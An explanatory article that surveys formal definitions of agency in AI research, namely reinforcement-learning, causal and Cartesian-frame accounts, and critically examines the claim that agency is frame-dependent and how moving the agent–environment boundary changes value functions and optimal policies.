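# Frame-dependent and causal definitions of agency in AI research

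## What would a formal definition of an agent have to settle?

In AI research, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Robots, game-playing programs and trading software have long been called agents, and companies now use the term for language models that browse the web, run code and send email on a user's behalf. It is less clear what properties a system must have to count as an agent. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards) and causal modelling (the mathematics of cause and effect) have proposed exact definitions, meant to classify systems that nobody has labelled in advance.

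A rock rolling down a hill, a thermostat that switches on a heater when the room cools, a trained program that picks moves in Go, and a language model that books a flight through a web browser all produce outputs that an observer can describe as serving an end, even if the rock's end is only to reach the bottom. Most people would refuse to call the rock an agent and would hesitate over the thermostat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used those two cases to ask what principle could decide whether something is an agent, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) took up his question for reinforcement learning in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*.

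Existing definitions disagree about whether language models are agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires goals, a way of generating policies, memory and an interface with an environment. A stateless language model, which keeps nothing from one interaction to the next, does not meet the memory and goal requirements. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) considers the older textbook definition of an agent as a system that maximises utility, a numerical score over outcomes. It points out that chatbots already meet this definition once companies tune them on users' approval, which suggests that the definition is looser than it looks. Philosophers often use different criteria. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often speak of agents without presupposing subjectivity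 or robust moral responsibility.

### The loop of agent and environment

Reinforcement learning has the most explicit mathematical picture of an agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook (2018), presents it as a loop. At each time step the agent receives the state of its environment, or an observation of it if part of the state is hidden, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The agent's goal is to maximize the total reward over time.

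The environment in this loop is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any information about the past that affects the future.

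One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its only two states are a high battery and a low battery. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go home and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs out, the robot loses 3 points and someone has to rescue and recharge it.

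In an example with invented numbers, a search earns 2 cans on average and a wait earns 1. A search begun on a high battery leaves it high three times in four, and a search begun on a low battery runs it flat two times in five. A robot that searches on high and waits on low soon gets stuck on low, earning 1 can per step. If it recharges on low instead, it earns nothing on that step but then gets four searches, on average, before the battery is low again. That gives it 8 cans in 5 steps, or 1.6 per step, while constant searching averages about 1.23. Recharging looks worst on the step itself but earns the most in the long run, which is why the textbook defines the goal by cumulative reward.

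Nearly everything in that example describes the environment. Mathematically, the agent needs only a policy, and the best policy here is a two-line table: search on high, recharge on low. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that the field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process and its variants, but no standard model of an agent. They call the habit behind this the "environment spotlight". (The other two dogmas are treating learning as a search that ends once it finds a solution, and assuming that reward maximisation can express every goal.) They reject using a well-known algorithm as the missing model, such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring. Q-learning is only one way an agent could work inside, whereas the Markov decision process describes a whole family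 of decision problems.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) describe the reward hypothesis as the closest the standard formalism comes to a theory of the agent, because it at least gives an account of what a goal is. According to the hypothesis, all goals amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. Hamidi and Deacon doubt that this account fits organisms. A bacterium has to keep its temperature, acidity and salt balance each within limits it can survive, and they see these as constraints to satisfy rather than a single quantity to maximise.

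In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) propose a "canonical agent model" that does not refer to goals. They put two histories into the same state if both lead to the same predictions about the agent's future actions, whatever it observes from then on. A thermostat that only compares the current temperature with a set point needs one state. A thermostat that leaves the heater as it was while the temperature stays within a narrow band needs two, because within that band its next action depends on its last one.

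This does give whatever is labelled the agent a standard form. But Baltieri and colleagues model the environment in the same way, with actions and observations swapped, and nothing in the construction identifies which of the two is the agent. One could equally well model the room as the agent and the thermostat as its environment. A definition of agency has to distinguish the agent from its environment.

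### Seeing smoke and making smoke

Causal models offer one way to define an agent formally. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows for direct causal influence. Each variable has a rule that sets its value, or its probabilities, from the variables that point to it. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) gives the example of an arrow from fire to smoke.

Suppose a building has a fire on 1 day in 100, and smoke appears on 90% of days with a fire and 5% of days without one. Someone who sees smoke should raise the probability of fire from 1% to about 15%, because 0.9% of all days have both fire and smoke and 5.85% have smoke. If that person instead fills the building with smoke from a machine, the probability of fire stays at 1%. This intervention replaces the rule for smoke with a value set from outside and leaves every other rule unchanged, so the smoke no longer carries any information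 about fires. Causal modellers write the first probability as P(fire | smoke) and the second as P(fire | do(smoke)). Records of fire and smoke alone cannot determine the second probability, because a causal graph with an arrow from smoke to fire, rather than from fire to smoke, could fit the same records equally well and would imply a different answer.

An intervention can also change a rule without fixing a value, and this kind matters most for agency. In Levine's example, someone wires the thermostat's output to an air conditioner. When the temperature drops, the thermostat signals for more heat, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps signaling. A record of temperatures and switch positions from before the rewiring could not have distinguished this device from one that would have detected the change and reversed its switch.

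*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses that difference to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An installed thermostat does not meet this definition. Neither does a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because a wider pipe would not have produced a wider rock. More surprisingly, the Go program generally does not meet it either if its training has ended and its policy no longer changes, although Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent.

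### Four conditions

Adapting to changed consequences is only part of what people seem to want from an agent. Abel and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, list four conditions and require all of them:

1. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. It is the source of its own actions.
3. It has a goal.
4. It adapts, choosing its outputs in light of its inputs so as to serve the goal.

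The boundary between an agent and its environment need not match the physical edge of a body or machine. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, which usually puts a robot's motors and sensors, and the computation of its reward, outside the agent. A driver's actions could be defined as movements of the steering wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of destination, and Sutton and Barto ask in an exercise whether there is any reason to prefer one of these.

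For the second condition, Abel and colleagues contrast a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The wall moves, but the ball and its operator cause the movement. The source of the energy is not quite an adequate criterion. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) point out in *Defining Agency*, from which Abel and colleagues largely take their list, that a gliding bird still steers while the wind does nearly all the work. They also note that a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent. They don't require the agent to cause the whole movement, only to alter, at certain moments, the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as the diver does by jumping.

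Barandiaran and colleagues count three conditions because they combine having a goal and adapting to it into a single condition, which they call normativity. They apply these conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the interaction meet a norm of its own? | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
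| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming by chemotaxis, powered by its own metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten and the tremor are the most informative cases in this table because each fails only one condition. No case fails individuality alone, which fits Barandiaran and colleagues' view that individuality is a precondition for the other two conditions.

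The two papers' disagreement about boundaries matters more than their difference in the number of conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its own individuality, so a boundary that an observer draws for convenience does not qualify. Abel and colleagues require only that the system have a boundary. They then argue that whether a system meets each of their four conditions depends on a reference frame, which is the observer's prior choice of a boundary, a set of variables, a test for having a goal and a test for adapting.

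### A property or a relation

Much AI research treats agency as a property that a system has to a greater or lesser degree. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that increase agency, rather than defining it as all-or-nothing: the system can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a human in between, it behaves as if built for a quantifiable objective, and it makes coherent decisions over a long horizon. On this view, a program that compiles a literature review from one request has more agency than a search engine that leaves the reading and sorting to its user. A factory robot that runs for months without an operator may still have no agency, because its actions affect only the product it was built to make.

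Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, think this is the wrong sort of thing to measure. They hold that agency is a status that arises in social interaction and can vary with the observer and the setting, and they criticize in particular the talk of "increasing agency" in Chan and colleagues. They cite a study in which some people who had talked with a chatbot attributed an agent-like quality to it and others did not. They worry partly that a company could shift responsibility onto its model by persuading the public that the model is an agent. Chan and colleagues share this worry and say explicitly that calling a system agentic moves no responsibility away from humans, so the remaining disagreement is about what agency is.

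A mathematical result could support the individual view in that disagreement by recovering some fact about a system from its behaviour, regardless of who was watching, or by showing that every reasonable reference frame gives the same verdict. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that partly does the first. Suppose a system chooses between two treatments, the first of which can work only when a hidden variable is 1 and the second only when it is 0. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and slowly raises α. If the system seeks cures and switches treatments at α = 0.25, it is acting as if the first treatment cures three times as often as the second when each can work, because that ratio makes the two equally effective at α = 0.25. Richens and Everitt apply this method to many interventions. They prove that, in almost all decision problems of a certain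 class, the choices of any system that stays close to the best available policy under every intervention determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its score.

The theorem takes the variables and the utility function as given, though, so its conclusion about the system is relative to a frame that someone has already chosen. It also doesn't establish whether the system represents that causal model internally.

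The relational view would gain support from a formal result in which moving the system's boundary or dropping a variable from the graph changes whether the system counts as an agent, even though the system stays physically the same. That result would still fall short of Timaite and Castelle's claim, because choosing variables is a modelling decision that one person can make alone. To support their claim, a formal result would have to make the system's status as an agent depend on how people treat it and hold it to account.

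## What does the claim that agency is frame-dependent say, and does the argument for it hold?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues use a reference frame that includes one commitment for each of their four conditions for agency. They argue that each condition can hold in one frame and fail in another, and conclude that agency is relative to the frame. The argument is philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically, prove the claim formally or give a rule for choosing between frames, although they suggest that predictive usefulness could guide the choice.

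### The four claims

Abel and colleagues' first claim is that the observer chooses where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. An observer could draw a thermostat's boundary around the temperature sensor and switch, around those parts and the heater, or around the whole heated house. Turning on the heater is an action on the environment under the smallest boundary but an event inside the system under the largest. Nan Jiang had already found that some basic quantities in reinforcement learning change with the boundary.

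The second claim is that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer chooses. Suppose a causal graph contains the temperature reading, the thermostat's switch and the heater. The heater comes on because the thermostat closed the switch, so the action seems to start in the thermostat. If the observer adds a variable for the person who set the dial to 20 °C, they can trace the heating to that person instead. If the observer replaces the thermostat with variables for its parts, the heating starts with a metal strip that bends as it cools.

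The third claim is about goals. Every system maximises a utility function that gives all outcomes the same score, so even a rock has a goal unless the observer excludes such goals. In the formalism of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), every variable likewise counts as an agent with a constant utility function. The paper therefore defines a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs for at least two settings of the rules that govern the rest of the model. An installed thermostat fails this test because it follows the same rule whatever happens to the house. It would pass a test that accepts goals that predict behaviour, because "keep the room near 20 °C" predicts when the heater comes on. Behaviour alone cannot settle which test to use, since many utility functions fit the same behaviour.

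### Adapting, relative to what?

Abel and colleagues draw on a 1963 definition by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh and a theorem from their own earlier work to argue their fourth claim, that adaptivity depends on the frame.

Zadeh defines a system as adaptive relative to a family of conditions and a standard of acceptable performance if it meets the standard under every condition in the family. A thermostat that keeps a house between 19 and 21 °C whenever the outdoor temperature is between −10 and 15 °C is adaptive relative to those two ranges. But every system is adaptive relative to some choice of conditions and standard. Even a heater with no thermostat is adaptive if the observer narrows the range of weather enough or accepts any indoor temperature at which the pipes don't freeze.

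*Adaptive Control Theory*, an early encyclopaedia article for control engineers, describes a different kind of relativity. It treats an adaptive controller as a device that selects among a set of control policies, and points out that different sets can be chosen. A simple servo drives its output towards a target, much as a thermostat does. It counts as adaptive if each policy in the set is a fixed output voltage, because the servo then keeps changing policy.

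In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel, Precup and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They call the reference set of policies a basis. A basis generates a system if picking one policy from the basis after each new piece of history can reproduce the system's behaviour exactly. For example, the basis containing only "heater always on" and "heater always off" generates the thermostat, which behaves as if it picked "always on" whenever the reading is below 20 °C and "always off" otherwise. Relative to this basis, the thermostat keeps switching. According to their Theorem 3.1, every system in every environment has infinitely many bases that generate it without containing it.

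The proof works even for a thermostat that has jammed with the heater on. Suppose one policy turns the heater on at even time steps and off at odd ones, and another does the reverse. Neither is the jammed thermostat's policy, but alternating between them so as to always use the one that turns the heater on keeps it on at every step. (The actual proof uses numbered histories rather than time steps.) Three policies that take turns matching the jammed thermostat, each at every third step, also work, as do four that each match at every fourth, and so on, so there are infinitely many bases.

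The theorem shows that there is a basis relative to which the system switches policies, which is only half of what frame-dependence requires. The other half follows from another result in the same paper, that a system has no need to switch if the basis contains its own policy. So every system switches relative to some bases and not others.

This still doesn't quite match the condition that Abel and colleagues want to show is relative, because the jammed thermostat "switches" by the clock, regardless of the temperature, and the switching serves no goal. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same sixteen authors, proposes a measure that fits the condition better, though it also leaves out the goal. It defines plasticity as the highest amount of information that flows from a system's observations to its actions in any environment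 in a chosen set. If a room is equally likely to be warm or cold at each reading, a working thermostat has a plasticity of 1 bit per reading, while the jammed one has zero. The paper proves that a system with constant output has zero plasticity for every set of environments, so no choice of environments can make the jammed thermostat adaptive by this measure.

### Do the four claims add up?

Agency doesn't have to be frame-dependent just because each of its four conditions is. Suppose four observers judge the same thermostat in four frames, and each finds that a different condition fails while the other three hold. Each condition then varies with the frame, but all four observers agree that the thermostat is not an agent. To show that agency is frame-dependent, Abel and colleagues also need a frame in which all four conditions hold. They would then need only one other frame, in which at least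 one condition fails.

Such a frame is easy to build for the thermostat. The boundary goes around the sensor and switch, and the variables are the reading, the thermostat's rule, the heater and the room temperature. Keeping the room near 20 °C counts as a goal, and adaptation is judged against a basis of two rules, "always on" and "always off". The thermostat meets all four conditions, and its switching between the two rules responds to the reading and serves the goal. If we add the thermostat's own rule to the basis and change nothing else, it no longer has to switch between rules, so relative to the new basis it isn't an agent. The conclusion is therefore right about the thermostat, although the four claims alone don't prove it.

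An observer's four commitments constrain one another, so a general proof cannot simply combine a favourable choice for each condition. The boundary determines the system's inputs and outputs, so the variables have to include these, and every policy in the basis has to map the inputs to the outputs. Even once the observer has fixed the boundary, the other choices still constrain one another. For example, an observer whose variables leave out the room temperature cannot attribute a goal about it.

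The conditions on source and adaptation can conflict. If a system is the source of its actions only when nothing outside it causes them, then no system that responds to its inputs qualifies. An observer who wants both conditions to hold needs a looser test for source, such as whether changing the thermostat's own rule would change what the heater does.

A rock is a harder case than a thermostat. It might count as an agent if observers may use a loose test for source, a constant utility function and a basis like the one for the jammed thermostat. If they must exclude empty goals and require a system to respond to its inputs in a way that serves its goal, the rock may fail in every remaining frame, and its status would then not depend on the frame. Abel and colleagues give no rule for separating acceptable frames from unacceptable ones, so their argument works for thermostats and similar systems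 but not for everything.

### Measuring agency and being an agent

The thesis could be a claim about measurement, that anyone who tests for agency has to fix a frame first. It could also be a claim about agency itself, that the thermostat is or isn't an agent only relative to a given frame. On a more radical reading, every frame is as good as any other, so observers may call the thermostat an agent or not as they please.

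The argument supports the claim that measurements of agency depend on a frame, but it needs a further premise to show that agency itself does. Doctors testing for an infection must choose a test and a cut-off, and different choices can give different results for the same patient, but whether the patient is infected doesn't depend on those choices. To show that agency is different, Abel and colleagues would have to show that nothing about a system makes one frame the right one for it. Barandiaran and colleagues think something does, because an organism has its own individuality and norms. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes a similar view. It classes Kenton and colleagues' causal definition among approaches that model agents from the outside, notes that the results of these approaches may vary with the observer's assumptions, and looks for an account in which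 systems determine their own goals. The missing premise is easy to overlook because Abel and colleagues state that agency itself is frame-dependent and then explain this as a fact about how one measures it.

Another problem is that the test for a goal seems more like part of a definition than a viewpoint. Whether someone 180 cm tall counts as "tall" depends on the cut-off, but that doesn't make height relative to the observer. Similarly, two people who use different tests for a goal may mean different things by "goal". The boundary is a better candidate for real relativity, because two observers can mean the same thing by "agent" and still ask about different parts of the world. The basis is also a reasonable candidate, since the definition of switching stays the same when the reference set changes.

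The argument doesn't show that all frames are equally good, although Abel and colleagues invite that reading by calling the commitments arbitrary. The word can mean that the formalism leaves a choice open, as in mathematics, or that somebody chooses without a reason, as in ordinary speech. Abel and colleagues use both senses in a single passage of the 2023 paper. They call the basis an arbitrary choice and conjecture that any definition of continual learning will rest on some such choice, then conclude that the basis is not arbitrary, because memory, computing power and the available learning methods limit what a designer can use. The basis is arbitrary only in the mathematical sense. The formalism allows any basis, but someone who trains a neural network has an obvious one, which is the set of policies that the network's weights can represent.

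Other researchers have also defended this kind of openness. *Adaptive Control Theory* calls it "not a defect", and holds that once people agree on a point of view, they can use well-defined procedures to determine how adaptive a controller is. Its example is to reverse the sign of the input to a simple servo and to a human tracking a target. The servo starts to oscillate, while the human corrects in less than half a second. So even an observer who counts both as adaptive can detect a difference in what they adapt to. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes the choices in its definition of an agent, which lists two ways of grouping the system's states, two time horizons and a policy for maintaining the system. It compares systems only when these choices match. It denies that this makes agency "an arbitrary observer effect".

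### Velocity as a comparison

A quantity can be relative to a frame and still be measurable. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second through a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither figure is more correct, and anyone who knows the train's velocity can convert one into the other. Some quantities are the same in both frames, such as the 1 metre per second difference in velocity between the walker and a seated passenger, or the walker's acceleration when the train's velocity is constant.

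Agency has no general conversion rule like this. Someone who knows whether a thermostat counts as an agent in one frame generally has to work it out again for another. It is also unclear exactly which frames a general rule would have to cover, because Abel and colleagues don't define a frame mathematically, and no later paper appears to do so. But there are rules for two special cases.

One case is swapping the agent and the environment. Abel and colleagues pair plasticity with empowerment, which measures how much information flows in the opposite direction, from a system's actions to its observations. They prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. This gives a rule for converting between the two frames, since an observer who relabels the room as the agent and the thermostat as its environment exchanges the two values. If both measures cover the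 same stretch of interaction, their sum is the total information exchanged, which the swap doesn't change.

It also causes trouble for their tentative definition, on which a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. For any given pair, the room would then be an agent whenever the thermostat is. They also show that any system in a fully deterministic environment has zero plasticity. Swapping the roles shows that a fully deterministic thermostat has zero empowerment, because its readings already determine its actions, so they add no information about later readings. Its empowerment can be positive if the observer instead measures how much influence the best possible policy could have through the same sensor and switch. But then the observer has to choose a set of possible policies, which is one more commitment in the frame.

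The other case is moving from detailed variables to broader ones. Jørgensen and colleagues call a broad model an abstraction of a detailed one if two procedures give the same result. An experimenter can intervene in the detailed model and translate the outcome into broad variables, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the broad model. They prove that under three assumptions a broad variable cannot be a non-trivial agent:

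- Each detailed part that makes up the variable follows a rule that never responds to changes in the rules elsewhere.
- The broad model preserves every distinction among the variable's inputs.
- Interventions on the detailed model can produce every rule that the broad model allows.

So describing a group of installed thermostats as a single device does not make them a non-trivial agent, as long as the description preserves their inputs and allows only rules the thermostats could carry out.

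The assumption about inputs matters because a system that follows one fixed rule can appear to change its rule when its inputs are described more coarsely. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heater below 18 °C, and an observer records only whether the room was "cool", meaning below 20 °C. Nine in ten cool readings are below 18 °C in winter, but only two in ten are in autumn. The observer therefore sees the heater respond to a cool room much more often in winter, even though the thermostat follows the same rule all year.

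### Choosing frames by how well they predict

Abel and colleagues suggest that observers could choose among frames by how useful they are for prediction. Whether a frame gives accurate predictions is a matter of fact, so not all frames would be equally good. But this test wouldn't always pick out one frame, because people want to predict different things. A tenant who wants to know whether the heater will come on tonight can treat the thermostat as trying to reach 20 °C, but an electrician who wants to know what a loose wire will do needs a description of the parts.

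Jørgensen and colleagues tried something close to this rule in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and is harmed by the world total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treats each country as a single agent with its own utility function. A neural network translated the changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utility functions. The researchers compared the model's predictions with a baseline that predicts no response to the changes.

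The model's success depended on how the countries made decisions. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, the model's error was 95% lower than the baseline's. Under a vote that picks the median proposal, it was 88.6% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. If prediction is the criterion, an observer should treat the countries as agents under the two voting systems but not under random choice.

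The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the agent model may be able to fit almost anything. In the model, country c pollutes by the amount

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q,

where Q is the world total, α_c reflects how much the country wants to pollute, and δ_c reflects how much it minds the total. The researchers estimate δ_c separately, and the network sets α_c. But for any five pollution levels whatsoever, the choice α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q) makes the model reproduce them exactly. If the network can use information about all 1,000 citizens to set each α_c, it could learn to predict the votes accurately whether or not the countries behave like agents. A baseline that ignores the changes in preferences would not reveal this. A stricter test would let each country's α_c depend only on its own citizens, and would compare the agent model with an equally flexible model that contains no agents.

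## What changes when the boundary between agent and environment is moved?

An observer can move an agent's boundary without altering anything physical, so any difference the move makes must come from the description. Programs that learn Atari games are useful examples because they work in stages. An emulator runs the game and draws the screen, a short piece of code shrinks the picture, and a neural network uses the small picture to estimate how good each joystick move would be. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the line between agent and environment can go in several places along this chain. The program runs identically wherever the line goes, but the agent's input can change. If the shrinking code belongs to the environment, the agent receives small pictures, and if it belongs to the agent, the agent receives large ones. The early layers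 of the network could also go on either side. The line can even go so far back that the state the agent receives includes the state of the emulator's random number generator.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning concerns a function called Q*. It gives the highest total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and acts as well as possible from then on. Q* depends on the boundary as well as the game, because it takes the state as an input and the boundary determines what the state is.

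Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one possible action, which earns 0 in A and 1 in B. If the agent receives the situation as its state, Q* is 0 in A and 1 in B. If the environment includes a step that discards this information, the agent faces a single state with a random reward, and Q* is 0.5.

Several other quantities change with the boundary in the same way:

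- the value functions, which give the expected reward from each state or from each state and action
- the optimal policy and the optimal value, which is what that policy earns on average from the start
- the Bellman operator, which updates an estimate of value using the estimate one step later, and the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between the two

The expected return of a fixed policy does not change. In the example it is 0.5 under both boundaries.

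Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for this dependence on the boundary, but the proposition concerns realizability, the assumption that the functions a learner can represent include Q*. Jiang proves that for any sample size n and any δ > 0, there are problems in which no algorithm can tell from n naturally generated data points, with a success rate above 1/2 + δ, whether a class of functions is realizable, even up to a small error ε.

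The proof uses a class with a single function, which always predicts 1/2. An adversary picks at random between two worlds. In one, every label is a fresh coin toss, so 1/2 is the best possible prediction. In the other, each input has a fixed label of 0 or 1, chosen at random beforehand, so the prediction is always off by 1/2. As long as no input repeats, the data look the same in both worlds. With a million possible inputs and 100 data points, the chance of a repeat is about 0.5%, so no algorithm can beat random guessing at identifying the world by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

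The proposition is connected to boundaries. An experimenter could tell the two worlds apart by returning to the same input and drawing a second label, but would first have to decide what counts as the same input. In a simulator, restoring all of the memory, including the random number generator, makes the next event repeat exactly, while restoring everything except the generator means the event can differ. Both resets are legitimate, and each corresponds to a different boundary.

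### A lever that slips

Suppose a program chooses once between two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0. The program always chooses left, but a faulty motor pulls the wrong lever 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9.

If the motor belongs to the environment, choosing left has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and choosing right has an expected reward of 0.1. The agent chooses left, so no policy can do better. If the motor belongs to the agent, the agent's action is moving a lever, not choosing one. The best policy is then to move the left lever every time, for a reward of 1. The agent, now the program and motor together, moves it only 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.1 below the maximum. Its behaviour also looks less goal-directed.

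Jiang discusses a more extreme choice, "boundary 0", which makes every environment deterministic. Any random transition can be written as s′ = T(s, a, σ), where T is a fixed function and σ is a random number. If the environment draws every σ at the start and the state includes them all, nothing random happens afterwards. Here σ determines whether the motor will slip, so an agent that knew σ could choose right whenever the motor was about to slip, and would always earn 1.

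| Where the slip goes | Value of "left" | Best policy | Best value | Actual return | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the environment, unpredictable | 0.9 | Choose left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| In the agent | 1 | Move the left lever | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| In the state, known in advance | 1 or 0, depending on σ | Left if the motor will work, right if it will slip | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The actual return is the same in every row because the same things happen. The shortfall differs because it is measured against the best available policy, and each boundary allows a different set of policies. The first row is useful for debugging the program, and the second for deciding whether to buy a new motor. The third row compares the program with one that can see the future, which is rarely a fair standard.

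That unfair standard can lead people to choose an unsuitable learning algorithm. Some algorithms have much better guarantees in deterministic environments, and every environment is deterministic under boundary 0. But an algorithm chosen for that reason would be trying to learn a Q* that depends on random numbers the learner never observes.

Jiang gives a worse case for imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert. In one version of a game, the player gets a reward of 1 at the end with probability p, and good play raises p from 0.5 towards 1. In a second version, the player instead enters room A with probability p and room B otherwise, and a different button gives the reward in each room. A learner that can't tell the rooms apart should always press A's button, so it still gets the reward with probability p and has reason to play well. An expert that can tell them apart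 always gets the reward, so it has no reason to raise p and may play the rest of the game at random. Its demonstrations can therefore be useless to the learner, even though its policy is optimal under its own boundary.

The right boundary might avoid these problems, but Jiang calls one natural definition of it "very brittle". This definition puts all the preprocessing in the environment, so that the state contains only the distinctions that the learner's functions make. Tiny numerical changes to the functions could make their outputs differ for every raw screen, and the boundary would then move all the way back to the raw screen.

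Jiang instead proves a guarantee that holds wherever the boundary is placed. It covers fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a function to observed rewards plus its own previous estimates of future reward. The assumptions refer to states only through the outputs of the learner's functions, averaged over data that real policies could generate, and those outputs are the same under every boundary. In the example with situations A and B, a learner that can represent only constants has a valid reward function, 0.5, because it matches the average reward. The guarantee compares the learned policy with the policy derived from such a valid function, instead of the usual comparison with the best policy of all. Jiang does not want to abandon the older kind of analysis, which is mathematically easier.

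This is good evidence that optimal values and optimal policies depend on the boundary. It is weaker evidence that agency does, because moving the boundary in the lever example changes whether the program looks flawless or slightly faulty, not whether it is an agent.

### Sticks and partners

Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of what the person acts and observes with. Co-author Anna Harutyunyan noted in a 2020 essay, *What is an agent?*, that one could plausibly draw the boundary around the person alone or around the person and the stick.

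A person tapping their way across a dark room with a stick is using it to sense the floor. If the stick is inside the boundary, their actions are movements of its tip and their observations are contacts at the tip. If they instead run a hand along the stick to look for cracks, they are sensing the stick itself, and it makes more sense to put it outside the boundary. Jiang's examples mostly concern how an agent processes its observations, but moving the boundary from the hand to the tip changes the actions as well. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the division between actions and observations can also change over time, as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

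The boundary can also include or exclude other agents. For example, two robots might each choose a door and succeed only if they choose the same one. If the second robot goes left 80% of the time, the first can treat it as part of an environment in which left succeeds with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If the second robot later learns to go left only 30% of the time, the first robot's environment has changed and right is now the better choice, although the rules of the two-robot game are the same.

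Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that this way of folding partners into the environment loses nothing as long as their policies stay fixed within an episode, meaning one run of the game. For every policy the first agent might follow, the probabilities of its states and actions and its expected return are the same as in the full game. To calculate the new environment, one averages over what the partners do:

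P_e(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₋₁) π_e(a₋₁ | s),

where a₁ is the first agent's action, a₋₁ stands for the partners' actions, π_e is their policy in episode e, and the sum runs over everything the partners might do.

The partners learn between episodes, so this environment drifts. Malenfant asks how long patterns stay common if most successful runs share them, such as finding a key before reaching a door. The time they are guaranteed to stay common is inversely proportional to the partners' learning rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles it. The guarantee is weaker when success is rare. If 10% of runs succeed, a shift of 1% in the probabilities of runs can lower the share of successful runs that contain a pattern by up to 10 percentage points.

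Malenfant describes this as learning that makes the boundary move. Strictly, the boundary stays around the first robot, and only the behaviour outside it changes. An observer who redraws the boundary around both robots sees a learning agent instead of a drifting environment.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant developed a theory that compares boundaries by what an agent can bring about, with no mention of reward. He set it out in 2020, beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, presented part of it to philosophers. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. If both sets are finite, the frame is just a table. Here is one for a person who must decide about an umbrella without knowing the weather:

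| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Take it** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **Leave it** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

An agent can ensure a property if some row contains only worlds that have it, and can prevent it if some row contains no world that has it. The agent controls the property if it can do both. This person can ensure that they stay dry by taking the umbrella, but they cannot prevent it, because the sun might shine. They control only whether they carry the umbrella.

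Two other boundaries give different tables of the same four worlds. If the boundary goes around the person and the weather together, the table has four rows and one column. This larger agent can ensure any of the four worlds, including sunshine with no umbrella. If the boundary leaves both outside, the table has one row and four columns, and the agent can ensure only what would happen anyway.

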